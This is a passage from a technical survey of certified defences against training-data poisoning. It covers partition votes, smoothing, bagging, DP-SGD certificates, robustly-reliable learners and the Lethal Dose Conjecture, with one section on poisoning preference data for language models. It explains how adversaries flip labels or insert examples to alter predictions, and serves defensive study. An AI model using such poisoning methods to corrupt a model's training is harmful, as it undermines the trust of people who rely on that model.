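| MNIST, any change | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 | 0.85% |
| MNIST, label flips | 1,200 | 50 | 81% | 96% | 485 | 0.81% |
| MNIST, label flips | 3,000 | 20 | 58% | 94% | 645 | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 0.010% |
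| CIFAR-10, any change | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none | none |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 1,000 | 89% | 91% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 250 | 200 | 86% | 90% | 124 | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 50 | 76% | 89% | 392 | 0.78% |

On MNIST, a model trained on only 20 images is wrong half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time. The wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits, so the correct digit usually wins by a wide margin. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small samples. When each model is trained on 50 images, the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images, so the median test image has no certificate. With 1,000 images each, there are only 50 models to vote, and the median certificate covers nine insertions or deletions, or four replacements.

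The certificates for label flips on CIFAR-10 are much larger because this defence assumes that the adversary can alter only the labels. It first learns features from all 50,000 images without using their labels, and every model builds on those features, so each needs only a few labelled examples. With 50 and 250 parts, the median certificates are at or next to the highest possible values, so they are limited by the number of parts rather than by disagreement among the models. An operator can rely on these certificates only if the adversary cannot alter the images.

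Training 3,000 small networks on MNIST took about 13 hours in total on one graphics processor, and training 50 on CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes. These jobs can run in parallel. Each prediction also requires running every model.

### Using the same votes better

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improved the certificate by letting models share data. If the training data is split into 50 parts, with one model trained on each, and 30 models vote "cat" and 10 vote "dog", the ordinary vote formula certifies the prediction against nine insertions or deletions. Finite Aggregation could instead split the data into 500 parts, each a tenth of the size, and train 500 models on ten parts each. Each model would see as much data as before, and each example would reach ten models, which still cast only 2% of the votes.

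The improvement comes from checking how those ten models voted. Suppose six voted for "cat", two for "dog" and two for something else. If the adversary makes all ten vote for "dog", the lead of "cat" over "dog" shrinks by two for each of the six "cat" votes, by one for each of the two other votes, and not at all for the two "dog" votes. The total is 14, while the ordinary formula assumes 20. If the overall vote is 300 to 100 and every small part is like this one, the lead of 200 survives 14 changes instead of nine.

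In practice, some small parts go mostly to models that voted for "cat". The certificate has to cover an adversary who picks those parts first, so the measured gains are smaller. Wang and colleagues raised the certified share of test images by up to 3.05% on MNIST and 3.87% on CIFAR-10, without changing clean accuracy. The method needs ten times as many models in this example.

Run-off Election, which Rezaei and colleagues published in 2023, holds two rounds of voting. The two classes with the most first-round votes advance, and every model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and at most six for any other class. A single round would certify the prediction against three changes. In the second round, the models that voted for other classes vote for "cat" or "dog" instead, and "cat" might win by 35 to 15, which would certify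 the prediction against nine.

The adversary could also try to keep "cat" out of the second round, but it would have to bring two other classes level with "cat", which takes at least eight changes. If "cat" would beat every other class by as much as it beats "dog", the certificate is therefore seven.

These refinements help most when the vote is divided, but they cannot remove the tradeoff between having many parts and having accurate models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition votes with the most data-efficient learner are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

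### Random labels and random subsamples

Before partition votes, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) used *randomized smoothing* to certify single predictions against label flips. As Levine and Feizi describe it, the method flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a classifier, and predicts the label that would be chosen most often if this were repeated many times. The random flips partly hide the adversary's flips.

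Suppose there are two classes and the noise flips each training label with probability 40%. A label that was originally 1 comes out as 1 with probability 60%, or 40% if the adversary has flipped it. Each adversarial flip therefore changes the probability of any set of noisy labels by a factor of at most 1.5. If 99.9% of noisy training runs predict 1 at the test point, the other 0.1% can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per adversarial flip. The adversary then needs more than 15 flips to raise that share to one half and change the prediction. A tighter calculation certifies the prediction against at least 50 flips for the same vote.

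Training a network thousands of times on noisy labels would take a lot of computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use linear classifiers, trained on features learned without labels, and calculate the expected outcome directly. Their certificates are therefore deterministic, even though the method starts from random noise. Levine and Feizi report that the median certificate was 175 flips on CIFAR-10, or 0.35% of the labels. On MNIST, it was below 200 flips, and clean accuracy was under 60%.

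The gap was also large on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images. Smoothing certified fewer than 70% of test images against 2,000 label flips, while a specialised form of the partition vote certified 95.5% against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels. Certificates this large are possible if the images alone fall into two clear groups, because the labels are then needed only to identify which group is which.

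*Bagging* trains each model on an independent random subsample, so one example can appear in many subsamples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved certificates for it. If each model trains on 1,000 of 50,000 images and the adversary replaces ten, a random subsample contains a replaced image with probability at most 20%. The prediction then cannot change if the winning class's vote share, taken over all possible subsamples, exceeds the runner-up's by more than 40 percentage points. Each replacement counts only once here, because the subsamples are drawn at random, regardless of the images' content.

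But nobody can train a model on every possible subsample. If 700 of 1,000 sampled models vote for a label, the true share across all subsamples could easily be 68%, and a certificate with 99.9% confidence must use a lower bound of about 65%. The certificate still has a small probability of being wrong, and it holds only if the adversary does not know the subsamples in advance.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10. With ten poisoned examples, Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of test images as correct, with no chance of error. The bagging defences certified fewer than 40%, with an error rate of 0.1%. With 20 poisoned examples, Deep Partition Aggregation certified about 34% and the bagging defences fewer than 25%. Wang and colleagues add that the error rate holds only for a test set of limited size, so errors accumulate as a deployed system makes more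 predictions.

These figures come from models trained on clean data. An adversary who inserts ten images cannot change the 46% of predictions that have a certificate of at least ten, but can lower their certificates by up to ten. Only the 34% with a clean certificate of at least 20 are sure to keep a certificate of ten after the attack, so a user who sees only the poisoned data can rely on fewer predictions than the 46% figure suggests.

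### Noise during training

A newer approach adds noise to the training steps instead of the labels. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates for DP-SGD, a standard training method from privacy research. At each step, DP-SGD takes a random batch of examples, limits how much any one example can change the model, and adds Gaussian noise. The operator trains many models this way and uses their most common prediction.

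The certificate limits how much b changes to the data can alter the probability of any outcome. Let P be the probability of some outcome on the data at hand and P′ its probability after the changes. For every factor c > 0, the analysis finds a small number δ(c) such that

P ≤ c · P′ + δ(c).

If the winning label has probability p₁ before the attack, its probability afterward is at least (p₁ − δ(c))/c. The same bound applies to the event that a model does not choose the runner-up, which has probability 1 − p₂ before the attack. The operator picks the c that makes each bound as large as possible. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, the winner still beats the runner-up.

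The partition vote is a special case. Picking one of the t models at random gives each label a probability equal to its share of the votes, and b insertions can affect the picked model with probability at most b/t. With c = 1 and δ = b/t, the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > 2b/t, which is the vote-margin rule.

According to the paper, the random batches and noise in DP-SGD together act almost like a single, larger amount of Gaussian noise, which lets us estimate a certificate. Suppose training makes eight passes over 50,000 images in batches of about 128, and the noise is ten times as large as the most that one image can contribute to a step. If 90% of the models predict the winning label and 10% the runner-up, the prediction is certified against about 89 insertions or deletions, or 0.18% of the data. Less noise would make the models more accurate but reduce the certificate in proportion.

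The paper also corrects an earlier analysis of DP-SGD, which did not account for the fact that b poisoned examples can push a step b times as far as one can. It obtains tighter certificates by treating each combination of insertions and deletions separately, which requires b + 1 calculations. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation is still the baseline for attacks that can change anything in the data.

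The operator has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of trained models, so these certificates again hold only with high probability. But unlike a partition vote alone, the method can cover an adversary who slightly alters the test image as well as altering the training data.

### Bounding what poison can do to one model

All of these methods need many models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead follows one ordinary training run and computes an interval for each parameter. Each interval contains every value that training could reach under a permitted attack. If all parameter values in these intervals give the same prediction at x, no permitted attack can change that prediction. The operator can repeat the calculation with larger attack budgets to find the largest one at which the prediction is still certified. The certificate is deterministic,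 and the method does not split the training data.

The difficulty is that the intervals grow. Suppose each example's gradient for a parameter lies between -1 and 1, the gradients are averaged over a batch of 100 examples, and the step size is 0.1. Replacing one example with a poisoned one can then shift the parameter by up to 0.002 in one step. If every batch contains a poisoned example, these shifts can add up to 2 after 1,000 steps. The gradients of the clean examples also depend on the parameters, so each interval has to allow for every gradient possible under the previous one. This can widen the intervals much faster than the poison itself would.

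*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends this approach to adversaries who can alter a small number of examples by any amount. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report that interval bounds can become useless after only a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

A loose bound may fail to certify a safe prediction, though it never certifies an unsafe one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids such failures for ordinary training procedures by solving exactly for the worst possible attack. However, exact search requires a lot of computation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for label flips was practical only with a few hundred training examples.

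### Label-flip certificates in 2026

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a faster exact method for a special kind of network and combined it with partition votes. The ordinary vote certificate assumes that a single flipped label can switch a model's vote. If each model withstands many flips, the adversary needs many flips for every vote it wants to switch.

Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and switching any one of them takes 50 flips. The ordinary formula certifies two flips. But the adversary has to switch three models to force a tie, which takes 150 flips, so the true certificate is 149. When some models take fewer flips to switch than others, the adversary chooses those that take the fewest. With more than two classes, this choice becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve in polynomial time.

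To find how many flips each model withstands, they use the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing the test point with the training examples. If they also restrict the influence of individual examples strongly enough, every training example receives the same weight whatever its label. For two classes, the prediction is then the sign of

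y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of example i, written as +1 or −1, and Qᵢ measures its similarity to the test point. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the winning side, one after another, until the sign changes. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −4, their sum is 7. Flipping the first 3 lowers the sum to 1, and flipping the second lowers it to −5, so the adversary needs two flips and the certificate is one.

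On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind, trained on all the data, certified some test images against 1,000 flips (2% of the labels), while the partition vote of Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared different numbers of parts for a second kind of model, kernel regression. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips (0.44% of the labels) with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 flips (0.59%) with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

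For these models, splitting the data more finely made the certificates worse. When each model already withstands many flips, training it on less data weakens the certificate more than adding voters strengthens it. In telling 1s from 7s, a single model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best vote of models of the same kind had a certified accuracy of zero.

The new medians are still below the 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST that Levine and Feizi reported in 2020, even though they leave out misclassified test points, which raises them. However, the newer method needs far fewer models, and some of its predictions withstand much larger attacks. Its certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. They are approximate for real networks, whose output differs slightly from that of the kernel method, by an amount that shrinks as the network gets wider.

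### Votes on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partition votes to language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time. It describes its certificates as conservative and tests a vote of 20 models against an actual attack. The attack poisoned 10% of a dataset of preferences between answers, enough to reach all 20 parts of the data, so a vote certificate could not cover it. Even so, in one test on a small language model, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against the vote.

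## Certificates that a prediction is correct

A stability certificate may be attached to a wrong label, since a bank that refuses everyone can certify all its refusals. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, defined a stronger guarantee. Their *robustly-reliable* learner returns a label and a number k for an input x, and the label must be the true one if two conditions hold:

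- The *target*, the function that gives every input its true label, belongs to the hypothesis class.
- The adversary changed at most k training examples.

The learner gives no guarantee for some inputs. An adversary who knows x and makes at most k changes cannot cause the learner to guarantee a wrong label, but it can lower k or prevent the learner from giving a guarantee. A bank that refuses everyone doesn't meet this definition, unless the class contains no other rule. Balcan and colleagues build on work by Rivest and Sloan (1988), who studied learners that predict only when they are certain, on unaltered data.

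### Keeping every hypothesis that could be true

Suppose the bank assumes that the adversary changed at most b records. The true cutoff fits all the clean records, and each change can add at most one error, so the true cutoff makes at most b errors on the records the bank received. If the bank keeps every cutoff that makes at most b errors, the true one is among them. When all the cutoffs it keeps give an applicant the same label, that label is correct. The inputs on which all the hypotheses in a set agree form the set's *agreement region*.

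If some cutoff separates 1,000 records perfectly and the budget is 10, the cutoff can move up past ten repaid loans or down past ten defaults before it makes too many errors. The cutoffs within this limit span about 20 records, or 2% of applicants, and all agree on the other 98%.

The learner can also work out the largest k for one applicant. Let e₁ be the smallest number of errors that any hypothesis predicting 1 at x makes on the received data, and e₀ the same for hypotheses predicting 0. The learner returns the label with the smaller number, and

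k = max(e₀, e₁) − 1.

For an applicant ranked 0.60, e₁ is 0 and e₀ is about 100, because a cutoff above this applicant contradicts about 100 repaid loans. The bank approves the loan with a guarantee of k = 99. If e₀ and e₁ are equal, the bank gives no guarantee.

Any program that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors can compute these numbers. To find e₀, the learner adds n + 1 copies of (x, 0) to the n examples it received. A hypothesis that predicts 1 at x now makes at least n + 1 errors, while one that predicts 0 there makes at most n, so the program returns a hypothesis that predicts 0.

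### Why no learner can certify more

Suppose two hypotheses each make at most b errors on the received data but disagree at x. Either could be the target, since an adversary could have caused that hypothesis's errors with at most b changes. A learner that guaranteed one label against b changes would be wrong if the other hypothesis were the target. On any received data, the agreement region is therefore the largest region a learner can certify without further assumptions.

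The adversary can shrink this region. Suppose an applicant is ranked 0.515 and 15 repaid loans lie between the applicant and the true cutoff. On clean data, k is 14. If the adversary flips seven of the 15 labels, the bank still approves, but k falls to 7. If it flips the eight nearest the applicant, e₀ and e₁ are both 7, and the bank gives no guarantee. If it also flips the repaid loan just above the applicant, the bank refuses with k = 7. The refusal is wrong, but the guarantee still holds because it covers at most seven changes and the adversary made nine.

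An adversary with budget b can remove the guarantee at x if some hypothesis disagrees with the target at x and on at most 2b clean examples. The adversary relabels half of those examples, so that both hypotheses make at most b errors. Balcan and colleagues proved that their learner keeps a certificate of at least b at all other points under any attack within that budget. In the bank example, b is 10, so the adversary can remove the guarantee only for applicants within 20 records of the cutoff on either side. About 96% of applicants therefore keep a certificate of at least 10 under every attack with ten changes, compared with 98% if the records are unaltered.

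These are the same 4% of applicants that a targeted adversary could make the bank misjudge when it minimised disagreements. A robustly-reliable bank may also misjudge them, but it doesn't certify those decisions as correct at the budget it planned for.

The bank can estimate the 96% from records that may already be poisoned. A hypothesis that disagrees with the target on at most 2b clean examples makes at most 3b errors on the received examples. If all hypotheses with at most 3b errors agree on an applicant, the guarantee for that applicant would survive any attack. With separable records and b = 10, this condition holds for about 94% of applicants. Balcan and colleagues suggest that an operator could use such an estimate to decide whether to deploy a system or collect more data first.

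### How much of the population gets a guarantee

For a general class, the answer depends on how widely nearly correct hypotheses differ from the target. Take all hypotheses that disagree with the target on at most a share r of inputs. Each is wrong on few inputs, but the inputs on which at least one of them is wrong may have a much larger total probability. The *disagreement coefficient* θ is the largest value of this total divided by r. With enough data, the share of inputs without a guarantee is at most

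θ · (2η + ε),

where ε allows for sampling error and requires on the order of d/ε² examples.

For thresholds, θ is 2 because the cutoff can move by r in either direction. For homogeneous halfspaces and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, θ is at most π√d. In an example from Balcan and colleagues with nine dimensions, 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 0.1%, the learner certifies over 80% of points. Calculating the exact area of the uncertified band around the equator gives about 86%. In 1,000 dimensions, the band covers about 95% of the sphere, so the learner can certify only about 5% of points.

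On the two circles with opposite labels, the learner certifies no predictions, even if it assumes that nobody changed any data. For any test point outside the sample, some tilted plane fits all the data but mislabels that point. The disagreement coefficient is infinite here. Stable Partition and Vote predicts at least 87% of these points correctly when an adversary changes 0.1% of the data, but without further assumptions, no learner can prove that any particular prediction is correct.

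### A fast algorithm for linear classifiers

Finding the halfspace with the fewest errors on poisoned data can take too long in high dimensions. Balcan and colleagues avoid this search when the inputs come from an *isotropic log-concave* distribution. Such a distribution, for example the standard Gaussian, has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave.

The learner first runs a noise-tolerant algorithm by Awasthi, Balcan and Long. This algorithm repeatedly refits the boundary to the examples in a narrow band around it, giving less weight to outliers in that band. The resulting halfspace has error of order η, so for these distributions its direction w is within Cη of the target's direction, for some constant C.

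Moving a unit vector by Cη changes its inner product with x by at most Cη times the length of x. So if x has length below α√d and lies at least Cαη√d from the learned boundary, every halfspace that could be the target gives x the same label. The learner certifies exactly these points, and it can check each one by computing one inner product and one length.

A point can go uncertified because it is too long or too close to the boundary. Raising the parameter α reduces the first group but enlarges the second. A random input is longer than α√d with probability at most e^(1−α), and the band near the boundary has probability of order αη√d. Setting α = ln(1/(η√d)) makes the total of order η√d, up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 100 and η = 0.01%, at most 0.3% of points are too long and at most about 2.8% · C are too close to the boundary, where C is a constant whose value the paper does not give.

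This adversary is weaker than the one in the general result. It knows the test point and the whole sample, but it can replace only a random subset of the examples, which includes each example with probability η. The algorithm needs the remaining examples to be a random sample from D, and an adversary who chose which examples to replace could prevent that. The guarantee can also fail, with small probability over the draw of the sample. Gao and colleagues' earlier result for halfspaces certified only stability and applied only to inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere.

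### Buying fewer labels

Labels can be expensive, for example if an expert has to translate each training sentence from a rare language. In *active learning*, the learner sees all the inputs and chooses which labels to request. Balcan and colleagues gave a rule for doing this under attack. The learner goes through the examples in order and keeps every hypothesis with at most b errors on the labels requested so far. It requests the next label only if those hypotheses disagree about it.

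When the algorithm finishes, its certified region is as large as the best possible one for a learner that requests every label. The algorithm requests on the order of θ · (b + d) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For thresholds with a million records and a budget of 100, this is at most about 3,600 labels.

The adversary can predict which labels the learner will request and corrupt the first b of them, so the learner may have to request b labels before it sees a genuine one. If the learner chooses at random and the adversary cannot see its choices, the number of labels it requests need not grow with n when η and ε are fixed, though the certified region is somewhat smaller.

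### When no hypothesis is perfect

With noisy labels, the target is no longer in the class, and the guarantee changes. The operator supplies a tolerance ν, and the learner keeps every hypothesis with at most b + νn errors. If these hypotheses agree on a test point, they give it the same label as every hypothesis with an error of at most ν on the clean data. This label can still be wrong, but only if all of those low-error hypotheses are wrong too.

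Suppose 4% of borrowers at every rank do the opposite of what the cutoff predicts. The best cutoff then makes about 40 errors on 1,000 records. If the bank sets ν to 4% and b to 10, it keeps cutoffs with up to 50 errors. Moving the cutoff past 100 records adds about 92 errors, so the bank keeps cutoffs within about 11 records of the best one on either side, and about 2.2% of applicants get no guarantee. If the bank cautiously sets ν to 6%, that share rises to about 6.5%. If it sets ν too low, it may discard the best cutoff, and the guarantee then doesn't cover the label that cutoff would give.

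### If the class is wrong

The guarantee can fail badly even without an attack if the true rule is outside the hypothesis class. Suppose everyone ranked above 0.99 defaults, perhaps because fraudsters invent perfect credit histories. A bank that uses thresholds has 1,000 records, and the ten ranked highest are defaults. For an applicant at 0.995, approving contradicts those ten records, while refusing contradicts about 490 repaid loans. The bank therefore approves the applicant with k = 489, and the applicant defaults.

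Every cutoff makes at least ten errors, so a bank that is sure the adversary changed fewer than ten records can conclude that the class of cutoffs is wrong. But a bank that allows for ten or more changes cannot tell whether those errors come from real fraudsters or poisoned records.

A larger class makes the assumption more likely to hold but weakens the guarantee. If the bank uses intervals instead of thresholds, it correctly refuses the applicant at 0.995, but k is only about 4 because an interval that includes this applicant contradicts about five defaults. If the bank allows every possible rule, it can guarantee nothing about an applicant unlike any in its records, because some rule fits all the data and gives that applicant the other label.

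Stability certificates need no assumption about the class, but data about past applicants cannot prove anything about a new one unless the target is restricted in some way.

### Limiting complexity instead of the class

Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address the problem of flexible classes by ranking functions according to complexity. The paper appeared in 2026 as *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners*. The user supplies a budget b, and the learner returns a label for x with two numbers, c_low and c_high. Among functions that make at most b errors, c_low is the lowest complexity of any that gives x the returned label, and c_high is the lowest complexity of any that gives x a different label. The returned label is correct if the adversary stayed within the budget and the target function's complexity is below c_high. If the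 two numbers are equal, the learner abstains.

For inputs on a line, complexity can be measured by the number of times the label switches between 0 and 1. The label switches once for a threshold and usually twice for an interval. The table shows the results for a bank that allows any number of switches, sets b = 10 and has 1,000 records separable by a threshold at 0.50.

| Applicant's rank | Fewest switches if approved | Fewest switches if refused | Result |
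|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 3 | 1 | Refuse, correct if the target has fewer than 3 switches |
| 0.505 | 1 | 1 | No guarantee |
| 0.700 | 1 | 3 | Approve, correct if the target has fewer than 3 switches |
| 0.995 | 1 | 2 | Approve, correct if the target has fewer than 2 switches |

At 0.700, a function with three switches can output "refuse" for this applicant alone and still fit every record. At 0.995, two switches are enough, because refusing everyone at the top contradicts only a few records. The bank can certify 98% of its decisions if it believes the target switches once, about 96% if it allows two switches, and none if it allows three.

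Changing the budget b can reverse the predicted label. In an example by Blum and Saless, no function with fewer than seven switches fits all the data. With b = 0, the learner labels the test point positive, and this label is correct if the target has fewer than nine switches. With b = 7, a function that is negative everywhere makes few enough errors, so the learner labels the point negative, which is correct only if the target never switches.

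Their adversary can only add examples, which makes the guarantee easier to preserve. A function that contradicts more than b genuine records stays excluded whatever the adversary adds, so additions cannot shrink the certified region. The bank's 98% therefore holds under every attack of this kind, whereas replacing records could lower it to 96%.

If the target has c switches and enough probability on either side of each, a sample of

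n = 2c · (2(b + 1) + 8 ln(2c/δ)) / ε

examples lets the learner certify a share 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. For b = 10, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this is about 2,600 examples for one switch and 15,500 for five.

### Complexity as distance from the boundary

In higher dimensions, the user may instead assume that the target function's label does not change close to the test point x. Blum and Saless allow any function and define its complexity as 1 divided by the distance from x to the nearest point with a different label. If b training examples may be wrong, a function can keep the label it gives x only as far as the (b + 1)th nearest example with a different label. The learner computes this distance for each possible label of x and predicts the label with the largest distance.

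This gives a useful guarantee on the two circles, where the original learner could certify nothing. With 10,000 examples and b = 10, the 11th nearest example on the test point's own circle is typically about 0.007 away, while all examples on the other circle are at least 2 away. The predicted label is therefore correct if the true boundary is more than about 0.007 from the test point. The boundary is actually 1 away, so this condition holds, but the learner cannot verify it from the data. The user needs some other reason to believe it.

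A related measure requires a wide margin around all the genuine training examples as well as the test point. With two classes, the learner builds a graph that connects examples with different labels if they are too close together for the assumed margin. At least one example in each connected pair must be poison, so the learner looks for the smallest set that includes an example from every such pair. A fast matching algorithm finds the size of this set. Blum and Saless proved that the problem is NP-hard with three or more classes.

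### Answering without retraining

The original general method must run an error-minimising program twice for every test point, so a bank with 10,000 applicants would need 20,000 training runs. For thresholds, the bank can count records instead, and the algorithm for linear classifiers needs only a simple formula, but most hypothesis classes have no such shortcut.

Blum and Saless found faster ways to compute several of their complexity measures. For label switches on a line, the learner fills in tables once, before any test point arrives. The tables list the fewest switches needed to the left and right of each position for every number of errors up to b. For a new applicant, the learner only tries each way of dividing b errors between the two sides, which is 11 ways when b = 10, however many records the bank has. For the margin around all examples, the learner updates an existing matching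 when the test point arrives instead of computing a new one. Blum and Saless acknowledge that these guarantees can still take a great deal of computation in general.

### Short proofs and numerical predictions

A person affected by a decision may want checkable evidence for it. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) propose giving them a small subset of the training data. Every hypothesis in the class that makes at most b errors on this subset must give the test point x the same label. This proves the label correct if the target is in the class and the adversary corrupted at most b examples in the full training data.

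In the bank example, 11 repaid loans by borrowers ranked below the applicant are enough for b = 10, because any cutoff that refuses the applicant contradicts all 11. For linear classifiers in m dimensions with no corruption, at most m + 1 positive examples are needed to prove that x is positive if x lies inside the convex hull of the positive examples. In the plane, three positive examples are enough if the triangle they form contains x.

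*Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) studies the problem for numerical labels, such as the amount a borrower will repay. It treats the budget as a small fixed number, far below n, and measures the distance between inputs as well as between labels.

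## How large a certificate can be

Some limits apply to every certificate, however the learner computes it. One set comes from adversarial risk, another from the attack with about √n changes, and a third, which is still partly conjectural, from the amount of clean data that a prediction needs.

### Limits from adversarial risk

An adversary with budget b cannot spoil any point that counts towards certified correctness at that budget, so

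CCor_b(S) ≤ 1 − R_b(S).

Every lower bound on adversarial risk therefore caps certified correctness. The dη bound of Hanneke and colleagues implies that, for nearly every class and any learner, average certified correctness is at most 1 − ηd/32 on some realizable distribution, provided ηd is at most 0.32. For larger ηd, their theorem only gives a cap of 99%. For d = 100 and η = 0.1%, the cap is 99.7%, and the sharper version of the lower bound reduces it to about 90%.

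Stable Partition and Vote certifies at least a 1 − 42ηd share of points at the same budget, so the smallest possible uncertified share on the worst distribution is of order dη. With noisy labels, the bound of Chornomaz and colleagues caps the certified share at 1 − OPT − √(dη)/36 on the worst distribution.

The caps can be much lower for particular learners and distributions. The table restates three attacks from earlier sections as caps.

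| Learner and distribution | Share of the data changed | Certified correctness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Two circles, any learner with clean error below 1 in 20,000 for every labelling | 3% | about 1% |
| Sphere in 1,000 dimensions, minimising disagreements | 1% | about 5% |
| One noisy input, any deterministic learner at its worst bias, n = 10,000 | 3.15% | 0.01% |

### Limits for a single point

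A cap on certified correctness still allows very large certificates at some points. The attack with about √n changes limits the certificate at a particular point. Suppose the learner gets that point wrong for 1% of clean training samples of 50,000 examples each. Then, on all but another 1% of samples, a correct prediction cannot have a certificate above about 680 replacements, or 1.4% of the data. Much larger certificates are possible only where the learner gives the same answer on virtually every clean sample.

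### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Some test points take more training data to predict accurately than others. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi propose that if predicting a point accurately takes about s clean examples, a defence trained on n examples can tolerate at most on the order of n/s poisoned ones. For example, if classifying a photograph takes 5,000 clean images, a defence trained on 50,000 images could tolerate at most on the order of 10 poisoned ones.

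The precise statement concerns a test point x, its most likely label y, and a set of plausible learners:

- Let s be the smallest sample size at which some plausible learner predicts y at x with probability at least τ, where τ is a constant such as 2/3.
- For every n and every plausible learner, an adversary who knows the distribution D can then lower the probability of predicting y to 1/K or less, where K is the number of labels. This takes at most C · n/s insertions and deletions on average, for some constant C.

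The statement would be false without the restriction to plausible learners. A learner that always outputs y needs no data and withstands every attack. One way to exclude it is to require that swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps them in the learner's predictions.

Intuitively, n/s is the number of examples the adversary must poison for a random subsample of s of the n examples to contain one poisoned example on average. This is not a proof, because one poisoned example among s need not change the prediction.

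A more formal argument compares D with a second distribution D′, under which x has a different best label. Let Δ be their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. It is possible to draw examples in pairs, one from D and one from D′, so that the two examples in a pair differ only with probability Δ. This has two consequences:

- If we draw m such pairs, the sample from D and the sample from D′ are identical with probability at least 1 − mΔ. A learner therefore needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell D from D′.
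- An adversary can replace every example from D with its partner. This changes nΔ examples on average, and the result has exactly the distribution of a clean sample from D′. The learner then predicts as if D′ were the truth.

If Δ is 0.02%, the learner needs on the order of 5,000 clean examples, and the adversary changes an average of 10 out of 50,000 examples.

### Cases with a proof

The paper proves the conjecture for two simple tasks. In the harder one, all inputs are equally likely and their labels are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise. With 5,000 inputs and ten possible labels, a learner given 5,000 clean examples has a 63% chance of having seen the test point x. Otherwise it has to guess, so it is right about 67% of the time. A sample of 50,000 contains x about ten times, but if the adversary deletes those copies, the learner can only guess.

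In the easier task, K inputs correspond one to one to K labels, as if a perfect feature extractor had already sorted the images into groups and the learner only had to name them. Learning this takes on the order of K examples. The adversary swaps two labels throughout the data, which changes 2n/K of the n examples on average, or a fifth of them when there are ten classes.

The third case has K classes, each a round Gaussian cloud with an unknown centre, and the best label for x is that of the nearest centre. The adversary shifts the second-nearest cloud until it becomes the nearest. If Δ is the total variation distance between that cloud and its shifted copy, the attack changes about nΔ/K examples. The paper proves that clean learning takes at least on the order of K/Δ examples, and concludes that the conjecture holds here too. However, that conclusion also requires roughly K/Δ examples to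 be enough for clean learning, because if s is much larger than K/Δ, then n/s is smaller than the number of changes in the attack.

### A problem with noisy labels

The same gap appears with the poisoned coin from the section on noisy labels. Suppose a single input has label 1 with probability 51%. The majority of about 4,100 clean labels is right 90% of the time, and no learner that treats the two labels alike can reach 90% with fewer. With a million labels, n/s is about 240. But about 510,000 of those labels are 1, so the adversary has to flip about 10,000 to reverse the majority.

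If the probability is 50.1% instead, s is about 410,000. With 100 million labels, n/s is again about 240, but the majority withstands about 100,000 flips. This gap grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant C works for all coins, and the conjecture as stated above cannot hold for noisy labels. For the coin, the majority tolerates on the order of nΔ changes, which is much larger than n/s.

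For whole populations, the n/s rule agrees with the worst-case rates from earlier sections. In the realizable case, learning to error ε takes s clean examples, with s of order d/ε. Setting the budget ηn equal to n/s gives ε = dη. In the agnostic case, s is of order d/ε², and the same step gives √(dη), which is the optimal rate up to logarithms. The conjecture covers every distribution, not only the worst one for each learner, which is what these rates describe.

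*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treats the statement as a conjecture, and no general proof seems to have appeared since. The paper describes two ways to extend the conjecture from one test point to a population, either by averaging the tolerable number of poisoned examples over test points or by taking the lowest.

### What the conjecture implies for partition votes

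If each model is trained on s of the n training examples, the vote has n/s voters. When 70% of them choose the winning label and 20% the runner-up, the certificate is about a quarter of n/s. Where the conjecture holds, no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But the constant matters when n/s is small. In the example with s = 5,000, there are ten voters, and even a unanimous vote certifies only four changes.

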